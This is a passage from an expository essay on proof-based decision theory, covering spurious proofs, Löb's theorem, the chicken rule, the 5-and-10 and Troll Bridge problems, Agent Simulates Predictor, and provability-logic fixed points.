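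An agent can choose badly even when its conditionals are true, as a reader of Slepnev's essay showed with a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose that instead of searching for proofs, the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to statements. The module gives 99 percent to "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 1" and to "if A() returns 2, then U() returns 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because its premise is false. Slepnev concluded that such a module could be both completely truthful and evil. The proof-search agent avoids this mistake because a short proof from the text of U() shows that action 1 leads to 1,000, and it finds that proof before choosing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that if an agent acts on the first proofs it finds, its choice can depend on the order of the search, and a spurious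 proof can mislead it.

### What the agent cannot prove about itself

It took one paragraph to show that A() returns 1, but the agent may be unable to find that argument itself. Will Sawin argued in the discussion of Nesov's essay that the agent cannot prove its own action, except possibly with a proof of the maximum length. If its search found a proof that A() returns 1 with some room left below LIMIT, a few more lines would prove that A() does not return 2, because a program returns only one number. That quickly implies "if A() returns 2, then U() returns a trillion". The agent would act on that conditional and return 2, so PA would have proved something false.

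The agent can't rule out finding a proof that action 2 has a higher payoff. We know it won't find one because we trust PA not to contradict itself, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency. An observer who reasons in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, can rule out such a proof and predict the agent's action in a few lines. PA can also prove that A() returns 1 by recording the agent's whole run, but that proof is much too long for the agent to find.

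One reader of Slepnev's essay suggested giving the agent its own decision rule as an axiom: if action 1 leads to u1, action 2 leads to u2, and u1 is greater than u2, then A() does not return 2. Another reader derived a contradiction from it. In Newcomb's problem, the steps are:

1. Action 1 leads to 1,000,000 and action 2 to 1,000, so by the axiom A() does not return 2.
2. "A() returns 2" is now a false premise, so it implies that U() returns 1,000,000,000.
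3. The axiom, with the roles of the two actions exchanged, compares this figure with the 1,000,000 for action 1, so A() does not return 1 either.

A() must still return one of the two actions. The second reader advised putting the rule that turns proofs into actions in the agent's program rather than in its axioms. The agent must not know its decision while it is working out what depends on that decision. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent ensures this by following the chicken rule. If the theory proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it.

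### Replacing the calls with constants

The agent doesn't need to search for proofs in the plain version of Newcomb's problem. It can get the same two payoffs by replacing both calls to A() with 1, running the result, and then doing the same with 2.

This method is close to causal decision theory. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a robot that follows that theory as simulating what would happen if something replaced the output signal of its decision-making component with a 0 or a 1. Its weakness is a disguised copy such as A2(), and a full example shows how proof search copes with one:

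```
def U():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if A() == 2 else 0)

def A2():
    return 3 - B()
```

Suppose B() runs the same search as A(), for the same conditionals about A(), but returns 3 minus the result. It then returns 2 when A() returns 1, and 1 when A() returns 2. A2() returns 3 minus B()'s result, so it always agrees with A() without calling A().

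The proof-search agent needs a slightly longer proof for this world. If A() returns 1, then B(), which performs the same search and subtracts the result from 3, returns 2, and A2() returns 3 − 2 = 1. The closed box is therefore full, and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, then B() returns 1 and A2() returns 2, so the closed box is empty and U() returns 1,000. The proof compares the two searches without running either. The agent takes only the closed box and gets 1,000,000.

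An agent that replaces calls with constants would leave the call to A2() unchanged, take both boxes and get only 1,000 from an accurate predictor. If the predictor is a rewritten copy of this agent, the regress returns and the trial runs never finish, because each one calls A2(), which starts another trial that calls A2() again.

Nesov pointed out that the call to the agent can also be disguised. U() then contains no visible call to A(), so both trial runs are identical. The proof-search agent can still work out how the payoff depends on its choice if it can prove that the programs in U() return the same value as A().

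A blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the same failure. A blackmailer has the agent's source code and can release a computer virus that will cost the agent 150 million dollars unless it pays him 100 million. He releases the virus only if he predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that treats the prediction as fixed reasons that, once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing. The blackmailer foresees that it will pay, so he releases the virus. A proof-search agent, by contrast, can prove that paying loses 100 million and refusing loses nothing, because the prediction depends on its choice. It therefore refuses, and the blackmailer never releases the virus.

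One might try to rescue the simpler method by finding every copy first and then replacing them all. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* takes a step in this direction by dividing an agent's reasoning into modules, including one that runs a program for a limited number of steps and another that looks for proofs that two programs return the same value. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that finding copies is enough. A copy may be written in another programming language or have deliberately confusing code. An opponent that matches the agent's move 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise is not a copy, but its move still depends on the agent's.

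Proof search doesn't need a separate step for locating the agent, because proving a conditional already requires establishing the connection between the agent and the world. The difficulty is then in finding the proof, and there may not be one that is short enough. No general method can decide for every pair of programs whether they return the same value, so this agent will also fail to recognize some disguised copies of itself.

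### Controlling a program without inputs

These examples support Nesov's claim that the agent must infer how the payoff depends on its action. He calls the statement that combines the two Newcomb conditionals a "moral argument" for taking one box. One of the conditionals has a false premise, so it contains no information about the real payoff, but the agent can't tell which one before it chooses.

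The agent therefore doesn't need a separate description of the world in which it takes both boxes. That possible world is a by-product of proofs about the one real program. Nesov concluded that the agent only has to care about what the real program returns, and that the values of the alternatives follow from the proofs.

A reader of Slepnev's essay objected that two programs can compute the same thing and still differ in what an agent with limited resources can prove about them. The reply was that how a program defines its output matters, rather than the output itself. If the agent takes one box, U() returns the same number as a program that consists of the single line `return 1000000`. But the one-line program returns 1,000,000 whichever action the agent takes, so the agent can't control its output.

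Slepnev intended the model to explain what it means that an agent "could" have acted differently. A() could take both boxes in the sense that it considers this action, proves a definite payoff for it, and can't find the contradiction. He warned that the explanation covers only an agent's own possible actions. If A() reasons about another program B() the same way, nothing stops it from proving what B() returns, and then every statement about B()'s other actions follows.

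### The cost of listing every proof

No real computer could carry out this search. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10^260 strings of length 200, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a formal proof about even a short program is much longer than 200 symbols. A reader told Slepnev that the algorithm was too slow even for his toy version of Newcomb's problem, and he agreed that it was "all completely impractical". He had wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself and its world can still compare actions it will not take, and the program's speed doesn't affect that. He suggested that a more realistic agent might listen for proofs, for example by reading books on game theory, and only check them, which is far easier than finding them.

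Soares and Fallenstein go further and offer a close relative of this agent as a definition of choosing the best policy. They think it is hard to justify much confidence in practical shortcuts without one. Since a definition doesn't have to run, they drop the limit on proof length and give the agent a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts. Benson-Tilsen (2014) also combines an unlimited search with a halting oracle, because the search might otherwise never end.

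The reader who complained about speed also doubted that the model could serve as a standard for faster methods. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, every route has a length regardless of which algorithm found it, so one can measure how much longer a fast method's route is than the shortest one. But in Slepnev's model, the payoff of an action the agent doesn't take has no meaning outside the agent's own search. Slepnev replied that people can see where U() calls the agent, even if the agent can't, so they can substitute different programs there and compare what U() returns. This works well when every call is visible, but in the world with A2(), replacing A() with a different program leaves the old predictor in place, so the comparison is no longer with an accurately predicted agent.

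Soares and Fallenstein themselves call the proof-based version "ultimately unsatisfactory". It can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist when chance affects the payoff, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

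## Proofs that make themselves true

Proof search ends the chain of nested runs but leaves a circular dependence. A() chooses an action based on what it proves about its actions, and that choice determines which of the proven conditionals have true premises. A conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true regardless of the payoff in it. An agent can therefore reject an action because of a valid proof that exists only because the agent rejects that action. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call reasoning about such logically impossible choices "counterpossible" and treat proof search as one of two ways to formalize it.

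### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

The standard example is a world with no predictor in it. The agent takes either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and keeps it:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5
```

The right choice is obvious, yet some proof-searching agents take the 5 dollars. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that go down a list of possible payoffs for each action and keep the first payoff that PA proves the action leads to. Suppose such an agent can always find out whether a proof exists, and that its lists look like this:

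```
def A():
    payoff_5 = first_provable(5, [5, 0, 10])
    payoff_10 = first_provable(10, [0, 5, 10])
    return 10 if payoff_10 > payoff_5 else 5
```

The agent doesn't take the 10 dollars, even though one would expect it to find payoffs of 5 and 10 and choose the larger. To see why, let p be the sentence "A() returns 5".

1. Suppose PA proves p.
2. A program returns only one number, so PA also proves that A() does not return 10.
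3. A refuted premise implies anything, so PA proves "if A() returns 10, then U() returns 0".
4. Since 0 is at the top of the list for taking 10 dollars, the agent sets payoff_10 to 0.
5. The text of U() shows that taking 5 dollars leads to 5, so the agent sets payoff_5 to 5.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, A() returns 5.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, and since PA is sound, the agent takes the 5 dollars.

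The agent believes nothing false here. The statement "If A() returns 10, then U() returns 0" is true because A() doesn't return 10. PA also proves that taking 10 dollars leads to 10, but the agent never reaches that proof in its list.

The same argument cannot show that the agent takes 10 dollars. The agent reaches the 10 on its list only if PA has no proof that taking 10 dollars leads to 0. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because a theory that proves any sentence unprovable also proves its own consistency. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the list. Steps 4 and 5 also require PA to prove what that order is, which is why Benson-Tilsen regards this kind of self-knowledge as dangerous.

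Agents that stop at the first proof for each action can fail in this way. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this failure because it checks every proof up to its limit. If PA refuted an action, the agent would also find a proof that the action has an absurdly high payoff.

The order of the lists can give the same protection. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent assigns each action either its true payoff or the top entry on its list. Suppose every list starts with the highest payoff possible in any world. If PA has refuted an action, that action appears to have this maximum payoff, so the agent would take either a refuted action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or an action whose true payoff is the maximum. Benson-Tilsen also shows that no other way of ordering the lists guarantees the best choice in every world of this kind.

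### A valid proof from a bad source

Instead of searching for proofs itself, an agent might only check proofs that something else supplies. Slepnev's 2012 essay *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can go wrong. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs in UDT, and wrote the example after Nesov and another reader asked for a formal version.

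In his world, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q(), gives the agent a proof. The agent accepts the proof if it is valid and shows that, for some action a and payoff u, taking a leads to exactly u and not taking a leads to at most u. If the proof fails this check, the agent solves the problem itself.

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
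    if is_valid_proof_of_best_action(proof):
        return action_named_in(proof)
    return solve_some_other_way()
```

The agent's task can be unsafe even though the agent accepts only valid mathematics. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) returns 1, then U() returns 5, and if it does not, then U() returns at most 5". Let Q() search through all proofs and return the first proof of X it finds. X and Q() mention each other, which quining allows.

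If X has a proof, Q() finds it and the agent returns 1. U() then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can verify all this, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". Löb's theorem then implies that X is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

Slepnev first tried to give the agent the proof directly. This cannot work because the proof would have to contain statements about an agent whose input is that same proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. Letting a program produce the proof solves the problem.

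This can happen without anyone sabotaging the agent. Suppose U() runs a long calculation in the branch that returns 10. The natural proof that this branch is better becomes longer, but the spurious proof stays about as short because it ignores that branch. A proof searcher designed to start with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct action, so a good result doesn't show that the agent reasoned well.

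Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* replaces the fixed limit with a rapidly growing function, such as f(L) = 10^L. The resulting agent handles Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. It fails on problems where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a problem in which only the agent's decision affects the payoff, but he had not found one.

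### Playing chicken with the universe

In April 2011 Nesov proposed a more direct remedy, which became the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately performs any action that implies an absurdity. Later that year Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there. Slepnev combined the two in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published that December.

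```
def A():
    for a in (1, 2):
        if provable("A() != a"):
            return a
    payoff = {}
    for a in (1, 2):
        payoff[a] = find_provable_payoff(a)   # give up if there is none
    return max(payoff, key=payoff.get)
```

The program first checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so takes that action. Otherwise it looks, for each action a, for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A() returns a, then U() returns u". It then returns the action with the highest payoff it found. The first step is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. PA corresponds to the driver who swerves, because if it is sound, it never proves that the agent will avoid an action. If it did, the agent would take that action and make the proven statement false.

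Two lemmas show that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that action 1 leads to 1,000,000 and that action 2 leads to 1,000. These are the two conditionals already derived from the text of U().

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 leads to 42. By Lemma 1 it also proves that action 1 leads to 1,000,000, so "A() returns 1" would imply 42 = 1,000,000, and PA would prove that A() does not return 1. The chicken rule would then make A() return 1, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it has no such proof. A second payoff for action 2 would likewise make PA prove that A() does not return 2. The rule would then make A() return 2, or 1 if PA also proved that A() does not return 1. Either way, PA would have proved something false.

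The agent therefore finds exactly the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and returns 1. The order of the search no longer matters, since each action has only one payoff to find. The same agent takes the 10 dollars in the previous problem.

Slepnev originally wrote that a proof against an action would make the theory inconsistent, and a reader, Misha, corrected this to "unsound". Whether the theory would be inconsistent or only unsound depends on whether the agent checks that action first. If the agent checks action 1 first and PA proved that A() does not return 1, the agent would return 1 immediately. PA could verify this and prove that A() does return 1, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA instead proved that A() does not return 2, the agent would return 2 unless PA had also ruled out action 1, in which case PA would be inconsistent. PA could therefore prove that its own consistency implies "A()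 returns 2". Since it had also proved that A() does not return 2, it would have to prove its own inconsistency. PA could do that and still be consistent, but it would be unsound.

PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because proving that some sentence is unprovable would prove PA consistent. But the proof that A() returns 1 doesn't have to take place in the theory that the agent searches. Someone who reasons in PA+2, which includes the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, can rule out both cases above and predict that the agent returns 1. The agent doesn't search PA+2, so this prediction doesn't affect what it does. A reader puzzled by the unprovability of Lemma 2 had assumed that the proof must be in the theory the agent searches, and so thought that any theory able to show that A() returns 1 must be unsound.

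### What the oracle answers

The agent finds out whether PA proves a given sentence by asking a halting oracle whether a particular program stops. The program lists all the proofs in PA and stops when it finds a proof of that sentence. A() only asks about programs of this kind, which never call A(), U() or the oracle, so it avoids the regress that could arise from asking about U(), which calls A(). The sentence may contain the name A(), but only as text in a formula, and checking a proof of it doesn't involve running the agent.

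The search for a payoff also ends. Before trying possible payoffs, the agent can ask the oracle whether a program that looks for a proof of "if A() returns a, then U() returns u", for any u, would stop. If it wouldn't, the agent gives up; otherwise, the agent tries values of u until it finds the right one. Counting each question to the oracle as one step, A() finishes in a finite number of steps that doesn't depend on how long U() runs.

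Some readers suspected a contradiction, and one proposed an agent that takes action b if the theory proves it will take a, and takes a otherwise. Slepnev replied that this shows only that the theory leaves some questions about the agent open. A halting oracle for ordinary programs does not have to answer questions about programs that consult it. A reader noted that such a requirement could not be stated properly, since the oracle's answers would then depend on themselves. Proofs in PA do have to cover an agent that uses the oracle, but they need to assume very little about the oracle itself. For the Newcomb proof, Slepnev thought it was enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

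No computer can contain a halting oracle, so nobody can build this agent. Slepnev responded that he wanted to define what it means to choose the best action, and that building a good optimizer was a later problem. The advantage of his definition over a search with a length limit is that the agent always returns the action that PA proves to be the best, if there is one, and its code contains no arbitrary number. Another reader suggested that a search that sometimes gives up might replace the oracle in easy cases such as Newcomb's problem, because the useful proofs there are short.

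### Alternatives to the rule

The chicken rule looks contrived, and readers of Slepnev's essay tried to do without it. One suggestion was to ignore any action that the theory rules out and take the best of the rest. Nesov objected that if the theory proves such an agent will take some action, the agent takes it without comparing it with any other, so the payoffs play no part in the decision.

Another reader suggested giving the agent a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random. Every action is then possible, so the agent can ask what usually happens when it takes each one. The difficulty appears in Newcomb's problem, where the world program calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Slepnev objected that if both calls become random together, the designer has told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out for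 itself.

If the calls become random independently of each other, an agent that normally takes both boxes wrongly learns that taking one box is worthless. On the rare occasions when it takes one box at random, the predictor has almost certainly predicted that it would take both, so the closed box is empty. The agent therefore keeps taking both boxes, and its belief is again self-fulfilling. The randomness has made it close to a causal decision theorist.

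Benson-Tilsen accepts that the chicken rule works for these agents but finds it unsatisfying, since the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

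### Deliberation and self-prediction

Philosophers had proposed a similar restriction decades earlier. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should not contain the agent's probabilities for the actions it is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended a closely related view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He argued in part that an agent who is certain it won't perform an action can't also treat that action as an option. An agent certain of choosing rationally would therefore have to rule out the worse options before comparing them, leaving it nothing to deliberate about.

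The 5-and-10 problem is a mechanical version of Levi's worry. The agent proves that it won't take the 10 dollars and then has no sensible way to evaluate taking them. But the example also counts against the claim that a deliberating agent cannot predict its own choice, because PA proves that this agent takes 5 dollars, and the agent can find the proof while it is still choosing. This self-prediction leads the agent to choose badly. The chicken rule prevents such predictions by making the agent do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

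The chicken rule is also much more permissive than Spohn's or Levi's thesis. It excludes only a proof that the agent won't take an action, so the agent may still be 99 percent sure of what it will do. Alan Hájek and other critics of the thesis think people often have such expectations about their own choices and can deliberate anyway. The rule is compatible with their view as long as the agent isn't completely certain.

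Evidence from outside the agent creates a further problem for the chicken rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number immediately before selecting it and at no other time, so someone with access to its brain scans can show that it will select 5. This causes no problem if the agent never sees the evidence, but if it accepts the result as an axiom before choosing, the chicken rule makes it take 10. The agent then behaves like the counterpredictive device with the two lights, and the axiom it accepted is false. Lemma 2 assumes that the theory's axioms are true whatever the agent does, but the truth of this axiom depends on the agent's choice.

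### When no payoff is provable

Slepnev admitted that one can easily write a world program in which the agent finds no answer. For example, action 1 might give 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always gives -1. PA can't prove that action 1 leads to 10. If PA were inconsistent, the chicken rule would make the agent take action 1 and get 0, and PA can't rule that case out. PA can't prove that action 1 leads to 0 either, because the agent would then prefer 0 to -1, take action 1 and get 10. So the agent gives up, although anyone who trusts PA would take action 1.

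A reader suggested treating an action without a provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that such a program would run, but he was reluctant to call its choice optimal. The value 0 is arbitrary, since adding 100 to every payoff would make the unknown action look much worse. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where the agent finds an answer would roughly match the "fair" ones, where only the agent's action affects the payoff, but he had no strong argument for this.

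Games between different programs are the most important hard case. Two identical agents do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because PA proves that they make the same move. A 2013 objection shows that a trivial difference between the agents can break this result. Suppose A() and B() both follow the chicken rule, but A() checks cooperation first and B() checks defection first. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0.

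PA can't prove its own consistency, so every payoff it proves must also be correct in the imaginary case where PA is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, and each agent takes the action it checks first. A() cooperates, B() defects, and A() gets 0, so 0 is the only payoff PA could prove for A()'s cooperation. PA also can't rule out the case where it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Each agent then takes the action it checks second. A() defects, B() cooperates, and A() gets 3, so 3 is the only payoff PA could prove for A()'s defection.

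The same reasoning gives B() the same two candidates. If A() found both payoffs, it would defect. Since PA is sound, it would then really get 3, so B() would have to cooperate. But B() either defects, because 3 is more than 0, or gives up. So A() cannot find both payoffs, and neither can B(). Both agents give up, even though the only difference between them is the order of a check that never affects what they do.

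A shared order would solve the problem, but two programmers working separately have no reason to choose the same one. The agents could instead go through the theorems of PA and take the first action that any theorem rules out, but then they would need to list the theorems in the same order. The chicken rule keeps the absurd cases from happening, but PA can't exclude them, so what the agent would do in them still affects the payoffs it can prove.

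### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an essay by Abram Demski, turns this dependence into a decision problem. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse path through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the simplest version this means that PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA_is_inconsistent else 10
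    return 0
```

*Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off the bridge in a tie. It has no separate chicken rule but behaves as if it had one. If PA proved that the agent won't cross, PA would also prove that crossing leads to 10, and the agent would cross.

Let s be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() returns −10".

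1. Suppose PA proves s, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The text of U() shows that not crossing leads to 0. The agent therefore crosses only if PA also proves that crossing leads to 0 or to 10.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that PA proves crossing leads to 10, and this makes the agent cross. PA can verify that, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA is inconsistent.
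5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.

So if PA proves s, then s is true, and PA can carry out this argument. By Löb's theorem, PA proves s. The agent concludes that crossing leads to −10 and doesn't cross, although the bridge would have held.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, because the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic.

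One reader thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player has to work out a move's consequences before judging it insane. If the player starts by assuming "I would have to be mad to play this, so the rest of my moves would be terrible", the move may look insane only because the player avoids it.

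In a version with probabilities, the agent makes a worse mistake. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-0 rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion, when one would expect it to weigh a small risk of an explosion against a likely gain of 10. So it refuses to cross even if the explosion would mean a loss of only 0.000001.

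Experience doesn't help either. Demski considers an agent that sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens, and a troll that also punishes random crossings. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves with time. Demski reports, without proving it, that an agent based on this method may cross safely for a long while, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards can also fail, but it gets across if it starts out optimistic. Demski therefore treats the problem as one for agents that reason logically.

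Readers of Slepnev's 2011 essay had suggested an obvious repair, which was to distrust strange proofs by calling a conditional "silly" if its shortest proof works by refuting its premise. Slepnev thought he could defeat such a criterion by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Scott Garrabrant later made a related conjecture about comparing the lengths of proofs. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case against it in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it leads to 10.

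PA can prove that if A() returns 1, A() must have found such a proof. In that case PA also proves that A() returns 1, and therefore that U() returns 10. Since U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, this makes PA inconsistent, so U() returns 0. PA thus proves that action 1 leads to 0 but not that it leads to 10, so comparing proof lengths favors the wrong conditional.

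Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because agents without a chicken rule are exposed to spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls, while agents with one are exposed to Troll Bridge. He leaves open whether a full theory of impossible choices would solve both problems or whether Troll Bridge is too hard. The chicken rule still seems worth having, since ordinary spurious proofs can make an agent turn down 10 dollars in the simplest possible world.

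### A predictor that the agent can predict

The oracle also gives the agent a power that can hurt it. In the problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher described, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out the prediction, but the predictor can't follow the agent's whole computation. Suppose the predictor checks every proof up to some fixed length and fills the closed box only if one of them shows that the agent takes one box:

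```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return closed_box + (1000 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor's search always ends, so PA can prove the search's result by recording every step. This proof may be very long, but the oracle finds proofs of any length. Once the prediction is proved, the agent can also prove that taking both boxes pays exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains, so it takes both. A sound predictor therefore never finds a proof that the agent takes one box. As a result, the closed box is empty and the agent gets 1,000, while the one-line program `return 1` gets 1,000,000.

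The chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent has proved nothing about its own choice. All its conditionals are correct, and it can prove only one payoff for each action. The problem is that a fact about the predictor looks fixed to the agent but depends on how the agent reasons.

One reply is that the problem is unfair because the predictor responds to how easily it can prove what the agent does, so two programs that both take one box may get different payoffs. But a predictor with limited resources has to rely on whatever reasoning it can follow, and an agent that meets people will meet such predictors. The agent might also be able to prove that relying on very long proofs leaves it with only 1,000. As written, though, the agent can't use this result, because its program has no way to ignore a proof it has found.

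Giving one side more power doesn't always lead to this result. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) presents formal cases, based on a model by Slepnev, in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms that can prove the weaker theory is sound. Each program can then predict the other in some sense. The proof-searching agent takes one box for the right reasons in one case, and takes both boxes in the other.

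*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses another game from Slepnev with the same structure, this time about bargaining. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent simulates the human, sees the number n, and does best by writing 10 − n. A human who expects this can write 9, which leaves the agent with 1. The human gets most of the money without simulating anything, because the human only needs to know that the agent will treat the human's number as fixed.

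## Agent and world as equations in provability logic

The arguments about proof-searching agents relied on which statements PA proves and on a few general laws such as Löb's theorem, and depended little on how the programs were written. Provability logic consists of exactly these laws. In it, the agent and the world become two short equations, and one can work out what the agent does by hand with a small table.

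Logicians call the standard system GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain variables that stand for statements, the usual connectives (and, or, not, if) and the box. They may also contain ⊤, a trivially true statement, and ⊥, a trivially false one such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Apart from ordinary propositional logic, GL has two axioms and one rule:

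- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p
- If GL proves p, then GL proves □p.

The second axiom is Löb's theorem, stated as a fact that PA can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in this form in 1963, in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that didn't discuss arithmetic. GL doesn't need □p → □□p as an axiom because it follows from the second axiom when p is replaced by p ∧ □p. GL cannot include □p → p, since one instance of it is □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA.

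Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these laws are complete: GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences. A calculation in GL can therefore replace a long argument about proofs in PA. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report what is, to their knowledge, the first fully computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem.

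### Two equations

Take the world with the two bills again, where U() returns 10 if the agent takes the 10-dollar bill and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent takes the 10 dollars if PA proves that doing so leads to a payoff of 10, and takes the 5 dollars if PA doesn't prove this. Let a be "A() takes the 10 dollars" and u be "U() returns 10". Then the two programs become:

- agent: a ↔ □(a → u)
- world: u ↔ a

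In the agent's equation, every variable on the right is inside a box, so the formula is fully modalized. In the world's equation, the variable a appears outside any box. The equations differ because U() runs the agent and uses the result, while A() can only check whether something about U() is provable.

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, restated his halting-oracle agent as equations in provability logic. (The date is from the Alignment Forum's copy, and others were already building on the essay in 2014.) In a comment on the essay, Benja Fallenstein proposed a general definition of a decision theory as a set of fully modalized formulas, one for each action, and of a decision problem as a set of formulas, one for each outcome, which don't have to be modalized.

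Without the provability operator □, the equations describe agents that simulate. The agent that ran U() in Newcomb's problem and took one box if the result was 1,000,000 has the equation a ↔ u, where a now means taking one box and u means a payoff of 1,000,000. The world's equation is u ↔ a, so together they give only a ↔ a, which allows either action. The agent with the swapped last line has the equation a ↔ ¬u. Combined with the world's equation, this gives a ↔ ¬a, which no action satisfies.

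### What the box changes

Putting a box around the variable on the right removes both problems:

| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ □p | only ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | only ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA |

The third equation describes Henkin's sentence and the fourth describes Gödel's. One can always write the same solution in a longer way, so "only" means that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

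These are instances of two general theorems. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the **fixed-point theorem** in 1975: if every p in a formula F(p) stands inside a box, then GL proves H ↔ F(H) for some formula H without p. By the **uniqueness theorem**, if GL also proves K ↔ F(K), then GL proves H ↔ K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, self-reference is not really necessary here, because H has the same effect as a sentence that refers to itself, but H does not mention itself. Both theorems extend to several equations with several unknowns.

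If the right-hand side of an equation is a single boxed formula, as in p ↔ □F(p), replacing p inside the box with ⊤ gives the solution □F(⊤). *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) proves this for logics with two boxes by adapting a known proof for GL. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, and the solution of p ↔ □¬p is □⊥. Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, has a "not" in front of the box, so one first solves for q = ¬p. The equation becomes q ↔ □¬q, whose solution is □⊥, so p is ¬□⊥.

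For the agent with the two bills, replacing u with a turns the first equation into a ↔ □(a → a). Because a → a is a tautology, a is equivalent to ⊤, so the agent takes the 10 dollars.

This substitution works for any world, no matter how its formula uses a, because that formula enters the agent's formula only inside a box. Every a in the combined equation is therefore inside a box, and the theorems guarantee that the agent has exactly one action in that world, up to provable equivalence. Barasz and colleagues use the same theorems for programs that play each other.

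Slepnev tried the agent a ↔ □(a → o) on four possible outcomes o:

- If o is ⊤, then a is ⊤.
- If o is ⊥, then a ↔ □¬a, so a is □⊥, which is false.
- If o is a, then a is ⊤.
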